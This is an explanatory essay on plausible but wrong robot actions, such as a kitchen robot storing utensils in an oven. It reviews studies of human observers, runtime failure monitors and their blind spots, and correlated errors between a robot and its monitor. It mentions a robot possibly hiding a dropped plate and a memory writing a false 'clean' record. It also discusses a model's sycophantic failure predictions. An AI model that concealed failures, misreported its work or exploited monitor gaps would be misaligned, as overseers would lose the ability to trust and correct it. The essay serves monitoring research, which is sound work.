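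The 2016 example of the cleaning robot fits neither of Levine's stories well, although they sound similar. Levine told The Peterman Pod that the robot with the dropped plate "drives the base over so you can't see", but π0.5 learned by copying demonstrations, with no reward for an empty counter or an invisible mess. The written memory that probably produced the false record also learned from examples.

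Goal misgeneralisation is more plausible in the oven case. In ordinary demonstrations, putting utensils in a drawer also puts them out of sight, so a model could learn either goal and perform equally well. A stuck drawer would separate the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

The simpler possibility is that the robot had learned the right outcome but had no good response when the usual way of achieving it failed. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) provides some support for this, as it found that policies often continue with the next movement without checking whether the last one worked. In one case, a robot that was supposed to open a cabinet's top drawer went on to make a placing movement near a plate.

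Repeating the same test would not show whether the robot has a wrong goal or a poor fallback, because either can produce the same error every time. The experimenters would have to change the scene and see which outcome the robot preserves.

| Change to the kitchen | If the goal is to get utensils out of sight | If the oven is a poor fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The drawer works and the oven is already open | Some utensils go in the oven | The utensils go in the drawer |
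| The drawer is stuck, the oven is locked, and a clear box and an opaque box stand on the counter | The robot prefers the opaque box, wherever it stands | The choice depends on position or habit |

Another test is to supply what the robot might be missing. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes, but doesn't run, two such tests for software agents. One repeats the important information just before the decision, and the other gives the agent a way to ask for more. For the robot, developers could add "if the drawer is stuck, leave the utensils on the counter" to the request, or train it to call for help. If either change stopped the robot from using the oven, a poor fallback would be the more likely explanation. If neither did, the result would be ambiguous, since policies often fail to follow unfamiliar instructions.

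The plate case needs a different test because it involves the robot's memory. Physical Intelligence warns that a badly designed memory can cause "causal confusion", in which a model relies more heavily on misleading correlations. In demonstrations, for instance, a robot usually leaves the sink after washing a plate, so a model could learn to treat leaving the sink as a sign that the plate is clean.

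Experimenters could knock a plate to the floor in half the runs and compare where the robot's base goes next. If the base takes the same route in both halves, the robot hid the plate by accident. They could then place the fallen plate where the usual route would leave it in view. A robot that had learned to hide its failures should change its route, while one with a faulty memory should take the usual route and record the plate as clean.

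## Studies of people who watch robots fail

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that institutions have become very good at catching human mistakes. For example, hospital staff count surgical instruments so that none is left inside a patient, and casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. These defences should also work on an AI system that makes the same kinds of mistakes as people. Schneier and Sanders think that language models mostly make other kinds, and they suggest research into training models to make more human-like ones.

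This argument for seeing the oven error as good news relies on several properties of human mistakes, and a robot's error can look human without having those properties.

### What makes human mistakes easy to guard against

People can guess from experience where others will make mistakes, usually near the limits of their knowledge. The oven error partly fits this pattern, since an oven is a guessable place for a spoon. But experience with people doesn't help predict failures that depend on small changes of wording, like π0's failures with the toy toilet.

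Human mistakes also cluster. A student who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, so a teacher knows what to check. π0.5's errors in the LIBERO tests clustered around tasks it had trained on, which a robot's owner would probably not know. An owner who finds a spatula in the oven can't tell whether the robot makes mistakes with ovens, spatulas or stuck drawers.

The third property is that mistakes tend to come with signs of ignorance. The student who makes calculus mistakes will probably also answer "I don't know" to some questions. π0.5 gives no such sign, and neither did the robot that dropped the plate. Sensible robot errors therefore have the first two properties only partly, and the third hardly at all.

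Some defences against human error work without any of these properties. Counting instruments reveals a missing clamp regardless of why the surgeon mislaid it, and counting the utensils in a drawer would reveal a missing spatula. Schneier and Sanders also recommend asking a language model the same question several times and combining the answers, but this would help little with a robot that chooses the oven nearly every time.

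### Betting on a robot that bins the wrong object

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how observers judge different kinds of failure. In the study, 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in a bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The bet and rating were combined into a score for perceived reliability, or how likely people think the robot is to succeed, which ranged from −5 for the most confident bet on the coin to +5 for the most confident bet on the robot.

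The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. An operator controlled the arm remotely in every video, though participants didn't know this. The table shows how much the average score changed among people who saw only a failure. Violette and colleagues count freezing as a lapse, because the robot loses its plan partway through.

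| What the robot did | Type of failure | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | Slip | −3.40 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | Lapse | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | Mistake | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | Mistake | +0.19 |

These differences are uncertain. Each average comes from about 30 people and has a standard error of 0.8 to 0.9. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of failure type narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance (q = 0.068, against 0.05). Their test statistic implies that the type of failure explained about 7% of the variation in how people's scores changed.

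Forty-two percent of the people who saw the thermos go into the bin said the robot had succeeded, although the bottle was still on the table. They had money at stake, and they answered before learning whether they had lost it. This group had only about 26 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 60%.

Moving the thermos was a semantically sensible error, because a thermos resembles a bottle and the robot put it in the requested place. Putting a marker in a mug is tidy but unrelated to the request, and it lowered the robot's score more. One participant who saw the stapler video wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." Violette and colleagues suggest that observers may respond to similarity in meaning, or may give partial credit for the right destination. The videos can't separate these explanations, because the only video with a wrong destination also had a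 wrong object.

The study also can't show whose bets were well judged, because everyone went on to see two successes, whatever the first video had shown. By the end, 95% were betting on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. With a real policy, people who kept betting on the robot after it chose the wrong object might have lost money, because a robot that takes the wrong object out of habit will probably take it again, whereas a fumbled grasp may work on the next attempt.

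Observers also sometimes misread the cause of a failure. When asked whether the robot had difficulty physically moving the bottle, 29% gave an answer that didn't match the failure in their video. Most of them reported physical difficulty when the robot had frozen or made a wrong choice. An owner who made this error might have the gripper repaired when the problem was in the policy.

A failure did not measurably lower the robot's score if a success followed immediately. If a robot took the spatula back out of the oven, as Levine hopes, people would probably forgive it.

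### Repeated failures and robots that admit them

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) studied robot failures in person. Each of 54 participants solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, taking turns to place flat pieces on a printed outline. The researchers programmed the robot to fail in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a small triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it. Eighteen participants saw the same type of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each type once.

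The robot's responses to its failures also varied. Sometimes it said nothing. Sometimes it said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problems. At other times it named the failure, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected the mistake.

Participants rated how intelligent the robot was and how much they trusted it, but did not predict what it would do next. Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. Tabatabaei and colleagues report that repeating the same failure lowered ratings less than a mix of different failures did, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.36). Intelligence ratings differed significantly only after the second failure, and the difference had disappeared by the third. This is weak evidence that people mind a familiar error less than a new one.

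Whether the robot acknowledged its failure had a much clearer effect on trust. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the problem than if it said nothing (p < 0.001). Trust did not differ significantly between a vague acknowledgement and a full explanation with a correction. After the robot froze, acknowledgement made no significant difference.

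In this experiment, the robot's admissions were always true because the researchers had scripted both the failure and the response. A robot in everyday use would have to detect an error before it could admit it. People might come to treat its silence as a sign of success, which would make undetected errors harder to catch.

The misplaced triangle is the failure most like the oven error, and it left some people unsure whether they or the robot had made the mistake. One participant said, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." A shaking arm would be unlikely to make observers doubt themselves. Another participant found the error relatable because people sometimes make it too.

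Participants who saw all three failures considered freezing the least severe, but in the betting study freezing counted against the robot more than any wrong choice did. This is probably because the puzzle robot resumed and placed its piece, while the robot in the betting study's video gave up. A misplaced triangle also got in the way of the participant's work. How much people mind an error may therefore depend more on its consequences than on its type.

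### What people want to know besides the success rate

Developers usually describe a robot model's performance by its success rate. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, examined what else would help people without robotics experience decide whether to let a robot do a task. Their online study used real results and videos from three published evaluations, covering 16 tasks. For each task, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none:

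- the robot's estimated success rate on the task;
- its most likely way of failing, such as picking up an object other than the green tea;
- its past success rate on a similar task;
- a past failure on a similar task.

The "estimates" were accurate because they were the recorded results for that task. Participants rated how well informed and comfortable they felt, then watched the robot succeed or fail. After 11 exclusions, the data covered 101 people.

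Most people wanted all four kinds of information. Between 79% and 84% found the success rates useful, and between 63% and 71% found the failure descriptions useful. Each kind made people feel better informed, but only high success rates made them more comfortable with the robot. When asked what else would help, people mentioned the robot's strength and speed, how badly it could fail and whether it could recover. In a smaller study with a real arm and 14 people, one participant worried that a soup can might damage a ceramic floor.

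Of the three studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether people predict correctly. Sheidlower and colleagues counted participants as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot, and as predicting failure otherwise. Only the estimated success rate improved accuracy, and participants who had it were right 61.9% of the time. But the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right slightly more often.

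The failure descriptions did not improve accuracy, but the study scored only predictions of success or failure, and a description of how a robot fails gives little indication of how often it will. The descriptions might still help people prevent errors, since someone who knew that the robot might take the wrong bottle could move the other bottles away. The study did not measure whether the descriptions helped people anticipate the particular error they then saw.

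### Forecasting the next failure

There is more research on how people forecast the errors of language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other.

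When people do generalise, a more capable model can mislead them. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems may trust it with all mathematics, while using the first only for arithmetic. If the user has equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, the first model correctly solves every problem it is given, while the second gets a third wrong.

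To test for this in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A high α represents a user who relies on the model only when almost certain it will be right. GPT-4 had the best score of eight models for users who needed to be 50% sure, and the worst for users who needed to be 99% sure. The margin was small for the 99% group (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model), and the beliefs came from a program trained on the survey, not directly from people. The models are also old now. Still, the same mechanism could easily lead people who have seen a robot fold shirts to trust it with an iron.

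People also tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They had people predict how ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. People expected it to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, but its performance was unrelated to how hard humans found the problems.

The same paper contains the closest parallel to a sensible robot error. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one or recommend baby food. The answers were paired so that parents had rated both as equally useless but one as more reasonable. Among 905 participants, the unreasonable answers reduced trust by 75% more than the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw reasonable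 errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones.

So people lose less trust in a system after a sensible error than after a strange one, even when the sensible error is no more useful. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the chatbot was highly accurate overall, so its strange mistakes were not a sign of a worse system. How a company presents a system also affects people's forecasts. In another of their experiments, some participants worked with a human-like AI that had a name, and others with a neutral "black box". The best choice was to use the AI only for the problems that were hard for humans, but 34% of participants with the human-like AI chose to use it for everything, compared with 15% of those with the black box.

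A later experiment found no clear evidence that people avoid systems with unhuman errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Some people saw errors in the simplest diagrams, and others in the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Bids fell from $0.27 to $0.21 as errors increased, but they did not differ significantly between people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw it fail on hard ones ($0.25).

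Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly people can see what a tool can and can't do. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what to expect from it. By this reasoning, a robot that always failed in the same odd way could be easier to live with than one whose errors were sensible but varied. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its patterns.

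People don't always learn a system's pattern of errors by using it. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI assistant to look for blocked blood vessels in videos. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know or were unsure what types of errors it made. Most thought it erred equally on blocked and flowing vessels, even when the researchers had tuned it to make one kind of error more often. Telling people about the pattern can work better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants who received descriptions of how a model tended to fail were quicker to learn when to override it. A robot's owner might also benefit from a warning such as "often puts things in the usual place, even when told otherwise".

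### Plausible errors that reviewers miss

Anticipating an error doesn't help if the person then mistakes the result for a success. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared early language models with later ones, up to GPT-4. The early models often failed to give a usable answer. The later ones were right more often, but when they failed, they usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question. Human reviewers often accepted these answers. The reviewers' error rate was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and some anagrams, which are simple to check.

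Newer studies suggest that the problem persists with later models. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people rated AI explanations, some of which contained flawed reasoning. People who spotted the flaw gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, almost the same as for explanations without flaws (3.23). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that reviewers filled in gaps in fluent answers and struggled to spot contradictions.

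In *Confirmation bias* (2025), many successful participants caught a model's errors by questioning it and noticing contradictions in its answers. The paper warns that this would not work on a model whose errors are consistent with one another. The same applies to robots, because an observer can see that an erratic arm's movements are inconsistent, but a robot making a sensible error gives no such sign.

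Training robots on human approval could make the problem worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, and they support the claim with argument rather than an experiment. π0.5 learned by copying demonstrations, so training on approval did not produce the oven error. But if people like those in the thermos group scored a robot's practice attempts, they would reward it 42% of the time for binning the thermos. Schneier and Sanders' proposal to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily carries the same risk.

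However, Bowkis and colleagues also warn that reviewers may miss errors that no human would make, because they don't think to look for them. For robots, this may depend on whether the error is visible, since a jerking arm attracts attention but a false line in the robot's written memory does not.

A robot could also learn about its errors from the people around it. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) describes evidence that people's facial expressions, speech and body language contain information about a robot's failures. But a person's reaction is unlikely to reveal an error if they think the robot has succeeded.

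### How many errors foresight would have to prevent

Sensible errors may be easier to prevent than erratic ones but harder to notice, and a rough calculation shows how much prevention would make up for the errors people miss. If observers miss 5% of erratic failures and can't prevent any, 5 in every 100 go unnoticed. If they miss sensible errors at the thermos rate of 42%, they would have to foresee and prevent 88 of every 100 to bring the number that go unnoticed down to 5. If they missed 21%, they would still have to prevent 76.

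Locking the oven would be enough to prevent the errors of robot A in the earlier example, which put the utensils there in 90% of runs. Guarding four of robot B's five wrong places would prevent only 80% of its errors. However, the 5% figure is an assumption, and the 42% figure comes from a single kind of error in a short video.

The calculation also leaves out what people infer from a sensible error. Someone who sees a robot choose another container may conclude that it understands storage, and so expect it to know that plastic melts. The chatbot and betting studies both suggest that people make this kind of inference, but neither tested whether it led them to supervise a robot less closely.

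Researchers could use the same robot to measure how many errors people can foresee and how many they overlook. They could show one group a kitchen with a stuck drawer, ask them to name three places where the robot might put the utensils, and compare the answers with where it puts them in 30 rollouts. A second group could watch videos of the rollouts and say whether the robot had done what it was told.

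## Tests of software that detects robot failures

A runtime monitor is software that watches a robot and raises an alarm when the robot appears to be failing. People sometimes mistake a tidy wrong result for a success, so a monitor would be especially useful if it caught these errors. In tests, monitors have caught most erratic failures but have been less reliable when a robot moves smoothly towards the wrong outcome. None of the tests described here involved a robot that used the wrong container because the right one was stuck.

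### Monitors that use the robot's planned movements

When a policy replans before it has finished a chunk of movement, its old and new predictions overlap in time. Sentinel, a monitor developed at Stanford University, uses this overlap to detect erratic failures.

Suppose a policy predicts that the gripper will be 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm along the worktop over the next four steps. After carrying out the first step, it predicts again. If the new prediction begins with 20, 30 and 40, it matches the rest of the old one and the difference is zero. If the arm is about to turn back and the new prediction begins with 15, 5 and −5, the two differ by an average of 25 cm over those three steps.

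A policy may have several good ways to do a task, so two single predictions can differ harmlessly. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of predictions each time and measures the statistical distance D between the overlapping parts, as Agia (2026) explains in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. It adds up the distances over the attempt:

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

The alarm sounds when η passes a threshold. Agia set the threshold using only successful attempts, 95% of which stayed below it, so the method needs no examples of failure. In simulated tests with two robots closing a box, it caught 99% of erratic failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful attempts. When robots failed in a consistent way, it caught only 44% of the failures.

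Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe FIPER, a monitor from the Technical University of Munich, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It combines two warning signs: unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained one small network, on images from successful attempts only, to copy the outputs of another network whose weights were random and fixed. The copy is accurate only for scenes similar to those in the training images, so a large gap between the two outputs indicates an unfamiliar scene.

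To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many chunks of movement for the same scene and estimates their entropy. This is low when the samples cluster around a few clear options and high when they scatter. FIPER sums each measure over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are high:

alarm if ηₒ > γₒ and ηₐ > γₐ

Here ηₒ measures how unfamiliar the recent observations are, ηₐ measures how uncertain the recent actions are, and γₒ and γₐ are thresholds set from successful attempts.

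Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. With the setting that best balanced speed and accuracy, it caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. It also raised false alarms in 35% of successful attempts. An alarm that needed only one of the two signs caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful attempts.

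False alarms matter more when failures are rare. At these rates, if a robot failed 10 out of 100 attempts, FIPER would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones.

The policies in both studies had each learned a single task, so they could not carry out a different task by mistake. VLAs can, and their planned movements have been a weaker signal of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, counting only alarms that came no later than the failure. On a scale from 0 to 100, flagging attempts at random from the start would score about 20. Sentinel's consistency check scored between 17.5 and 36.4, depending on the model and the tasks. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Agia designed the check to detect failures as they happen, not in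 advance.

Podolinsky and colleagues' own monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that takes the VLA's internal state as input. They trained it on successful and failed attempts, and a language model labelled when and how each failure happened. When monitoring π0.5 on LIBERO's long tasks, it scored 75.1 on tasks included in its training and 47.9 on other tasks.

Consistency checks still work well for some tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested one on real robots controlled by π0.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.95 in a task with blocks, but only about 0.6 in tasks with a drawer and with cups. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a recurring failure that such a check would probably miss, in which the robot keeps failing while successive action chunks stay very similar.

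### Monitors that compare the video with the request

Sentinel has a separate check for consistent failures. It prompts a vision-language model with the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit to determine whether the robot is failing to make progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia considers this acceptable because failures of this kind develop slowly and rarely need an immediate response.

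In simulation, adding the video check raised the share of consistent failures caught from 44% to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. Agia then tested both checks on a real robot that tried 20 times to push a chair into place and failed ten times. The consistency check caught eight of the failures and GPT-4o's video check caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm.

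The 93% figure may overstate how well Sentinel would detect sensible errors. Agia gives an example of such an error, in which a policy confidently places an object in the wrong location, but describes the robots' behaviour in these tests as more obviously wrong, such as stalling or drifting away.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) focused on errors in which a robot does something meaningful that doesn't match the instruction. They made their training examples from successful demonstrations. Half kept their own instructions and counted as successes. The other half received instructions from different tasks of the same type and counted as failures. For example, a video of a robot lifting a red block might be paired with "lift the blue block". The movements are equally skilful in both halves, so the failures can be identified only by comparing the video with the instruction.

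Grislain and colleagues trained PaliGemma 2, a small vision-language model, on these pairs. They also added three classifiers that take input from different layers of the network, and the final answer is decided by a vote among the classifiers and the model. The counts below are calculated from the published scores for the best version in simulation, which used one camera, and for real recordings with two cameras.

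| Test | Monitor | Mismatches accepted | Correct attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | I-FailSense | 13 of 97 | 6 of 106 |
| Simulation | Qwen2.5-VL, without extra training | 57 of 97 | 8 of 106 |
| Simulation | GPT-4o, without extra training | 6 of 97 | 80 of 106 |
| Real robots | I-FailSense, trained in simulation | 11 of 138 | 94 of 138 |
| Real robots | I-FailSense, partly retrained on real recordings | 29 of 138 | 42 of 138 |
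| Real robots | Qwen2.5-VL, without extra training | 13 of 138 | 55 of 138 |

I-FailSense classified 91% of the simulated pairs correctly. The models without extra training did much worse. Qwen accepted most mismatches, while GPT-4o rejected most correct attempts.

The monitor's accuracy fell to 62% on real robots, mainly because it rejected two-thirds of the correct attempts. Retraining part of it on 6,000 real pairs raised accuracy to 74%, about the same as Qwen without extra training (75%). The retrained monitor still accepted one mismatch in five.

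I-FailSense also detected 89% of 400 failures in a different simulator, most of them physical errors such as failed grasps. But this test contained no successful attempts, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Siemens that tracks the stages of a task. From the instruction and the latest eight sets of camera images, it estimates the current stage, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the robot is failing and that the task is complete. It learned first from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras would capture after a given movement, and then from 52 or 100 labelled episodes.

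Ajith and colleagues connected RoboMonitor to a program that starts a prepared recovery routine when the robot fails. They ran 40 attempts at each of two tasks.

| | Simulated robot sorting tools | Real two-armed robot packing reels |
|---|---|---|
| Failure events detected | 11 of 12 | 15 of 18 |
| Successful recoveries | 11 of 11 | 13 of 15 |
| False recovery triggers | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 39 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

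These are the best results here for a monitor that also triggers repairs, but the real-robot test included only 18 events, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 94%. Ajith and colleagues mention failures such as missed grasps and dropped objects, but they do not report how many events involved the wrong object or place.

They also tested Gemini Robotics ER 2, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model from July 2026, on a separate set of recordings. With a few labelled examples in its prompt, it identified the stage correctly 75% of the time, compared with 93–94% for RoboMonitor, a small model trained for the task.

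### The oven case in each monitor

The table applies each design to the oven case. It is reasoning from how the monitors work, not a test result.

| Monitor | Signal in the oven case | Would it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency check | A jump when the robot leaves the drawer, then matching plans as it loads the oven | Only if the jump is large |
| Sentinel's video check | Utensils leaving the counter at a steady rate | Only if the vision-language model rejects the oven as storage |
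| FIPER | Perhaps an unfamiliar scene at the stuck drawer, but little scatter in the planned movements | Probably not, because it needs both signs |
| VLA-TuG | An internal state that may resemble those before failures in its training data | Unclear |
| I-FailSense | A skilful storing movement paired with the words "put away the utensils" | More likely if the request names the drawer |
| RoboMonitor | Picking, carrying and placing in the normal order | Probably not |

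Signals of consistency and uncertainty have trouble with a calm substitution because they measure how settled the robot's plan is, not whether the plan is right. Entropy illustrates the problem:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Robot A in the earlier example puts utensils in the oven in 90% of runs and on the counter in 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. Robot B chooses equally often among five wrong places, which gives 2.32 bits. A robot that correctly used the drawer in 90% of runs and the counter in 10% would also score 0.47 bits. An entropy alarm could distinguish robot B from the other two, but not robot A from the robot that usually gets the task right.

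To catch robot A's error, a monitor needs the person's original words as well as the robot's current subtask. If π0.5 generated the subtask "put the spoon in the oven" and the robot carried it out, a monitor that compared the movement only with the subtask would find that they matched.

The original words of the instruction may not be enough either. "Put away the utensils" doesn't mention an oven or a drawer, so the monitor also has to know what people normally leave unsaid, such as that they will look for the spoons in the usual drawer and may turn on the oven without checking inside. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot can perform every washing movement successfully without getting a cup clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable criterion. Putting utensils away needs one too, such as every spoon being in the cutlery drawer.

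Errors are easier to catch when the request states the criterion. In one of Podolinsky and colleagues' demonstrations, the instruction was to place the largest bowl in the left compartment of a drainer. VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the robot could make the calm, sensible-looking error of putting the bowl in the right-hand compartment, and a correction programmed for that type of failure moved the arm to the left. But this is a single demonstration, and Podolinsky and colleagues did not evaluate the corrections systematically.

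### Errors that robots and monitors share

A vision-language model can check whether an outcome makes sense, but π0.5 was also built on one. As Seligmann and colleagues note, π0.5's base model is PaliGemma, and I-FailSense is built on PaliGemma's successor. If both networks learned the same associations between utensils and containers, the monitor could miss the error it is supposed to catch.

None of the robot studies measured how often a policy and its monitor make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes as each other, and the overlap is large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. It warns that this affects the use of one model to judge another.

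*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a range the paper describes as typical for human forecasters of 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

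Such overlap could make a monitor miss more errors. Suppose a robot chooses the wrong container in 10 of every 100 tasks. If the monitor approves 10% of those wrong choices, it would miss one error per 100 tasks. If it approves half of them because both networks learned the same associations, it would miss five.

The problem may be smaller for robots than the results for language models suggest. Those models were all answering the same question, whereas a monitor has to assess an outcome it observes. A model might never account for the stuck drawer when planning, yet easily recognise that a spoon in an oven is in the wrong place.

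Whether a monitor catches the error also depends on its cause. If the robot used the oven because of a habit learned from its demonstrations, or because the handle was close, a monitor without the same bias has a good chance of flagging the error. If the robot chose the oven based on general knowledge about containers, a monitor trained on similar web data is more likely to miss it. Sensible errors may therefore be the hardest for this kind of monitor to catch.

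Developers could measure the overlap with little effort by showing the monitor pictures of utensils in every container in a kitchen, recording which containers it accepts, and comparing those with the containers the robot chooses when the drawer is stuck.

### Whether common sense can repair the error

On The Peterman Pod, Levine used driving to explain the suggestion that the robot should take the spatula out again. Drivers who come across a fire truck and traffic cones know to slow down, Levine said, even if they have never been in that situation and don't know the best response. A robot with similar common sense could recover from situations it had never practised.

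Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CycleVLA*, tested a system that works partly in this way:

1. They trained a VLA to estimate how much of the current subtask it has completed, along with its movements.
2. When the estimate reaches 90%, GPT-5.2 receives images from two cameras and the list of subtasks. It decides whether the robot should continue or return to an earlier subtask.
3. To return, the robot plays its recorded movements backwards.
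4. It then samples eight possible chunks of movement and carries out the one that is closest, on average, to the others.

On a real robot, the same policy completed 36 of 45 attempts without correction and 41 of 45 with it. In simulation, correction raised one model's success on LIBERO from 89.3% to 95.3%.

Ma and colleagues also interfered with the real robot. For example, as the gripper was about to close on a grape, a person swapped the grape for an aubergine. The system corrected about 80% of the errors that people introduced, but its success rate was lowest for swaps like this one. These results support part of Levine's suggestion, because a general-purpose model detected wrong objects and made the robot try again.

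The oven case would be harder to repair. In the grape test, the policy could usually do the right thing once it looked again, and the subtask list specified the grape. In the oven case, the drawer would still be stuck when the robot tried again. Playing the movements backwards restores the arm's position but doesn't move objects back, so the spoon would stay in the oven and the robot would need a new plan to open the oven, find the spoon and pick it up.

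Choosing the most typical of eight samples could also make the error more persistent. Ma and colleagues use this method because successful movements tend to cluster, while random errors scatter. Robot A's wrong movements also cluster, so the most typical one would usually involve the oven, as in the earlier vote among three runs.

Common sense can also lead to unnecessary repairs. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure. The success rate was about ten percentage points lower than with the same policy without correction, so the model had stopped many attempts that would have succeeded. Ma and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, meaning that the model tends to confirm a failure when asked to predict one. A kitchen robot with this tendency might take spoons out of the correct drawer.

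### Stopping to ask a person

The driver who slows down for the fire truck gains time but hasn't solved the problem. A robot could also gain time by stopping and asking what to do about the drawer. None of the monitors above was tested on a robot that asks for help. The tangram robot did ask people to fix its errors, but it followed a script.

Ajith and colleagues suggest using conformal methods to decide when a robot should involve a person, and cite a 2023 paper on robots that ask for help. Conformal methods use past results to set a threshold with a known error rate. For example, a planner can score the possible next steps, keep those above the threshold and ask a person if more than one remains.

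This would help with robot B, whose five options all have the same score. But robot A might never ask. If the oven scored 0.9, the counter 0.1 and the threshold was 0.2, only the oven would remain and the robot would carry on.

In the oven case, the failure that came before the mistake would be a better trigger. A robot could stop and ask after three unsuccessful pulls on a drawer, no matter how confident it was about the next step. It would need a counter or a memory of its attempts, which π0.5 lacks. MEM's written summary would not be a dependable substitute, because it is designed to omit failed attempts.

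If the robot in the earlier example asked for help at every FIPER alarm, it would interrupt someone about 41 times in 100 attempts, and 32 of those interruptions would be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues point out that reducing human involvement can lower costs, but that withholding necessary help can compromise safety or leave the task unfinished.

### Checks that need no judgement

A household or developer could list the places where utensils may go, instead of having software judge what is sensible. The robot would stop if it tried to put a utensil anywhere else. The tests above did not compare learned monitors with such lists, but we can work out which errors different lists would catch.

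| Check | What it requires | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the written subtask with the list | Access to the robot's subtasks | The subtask mentions the drawer but the arm goes to the oven |
| Compare the gripper's position with the list before it opens | An accurate map of the kitchen | Someone has moved a container since making the map |
| Put a switch on the oven door that stops the robot | A sensor and a link to the robot | The robot uses the bin instead |
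| Count the utensils in the drawer afterwards | A camera or a person, and the expected number | Where the missing utensils went |

These checks ignore the robot's confidence, so they work equally well whether it is confident or hesitant. They also don't rely on the same associations as the robot, unless someone uses a similar model to write the list. Even then, a person could review the list before the robot starts, and "oven" would be easy to spot among places for spoons.

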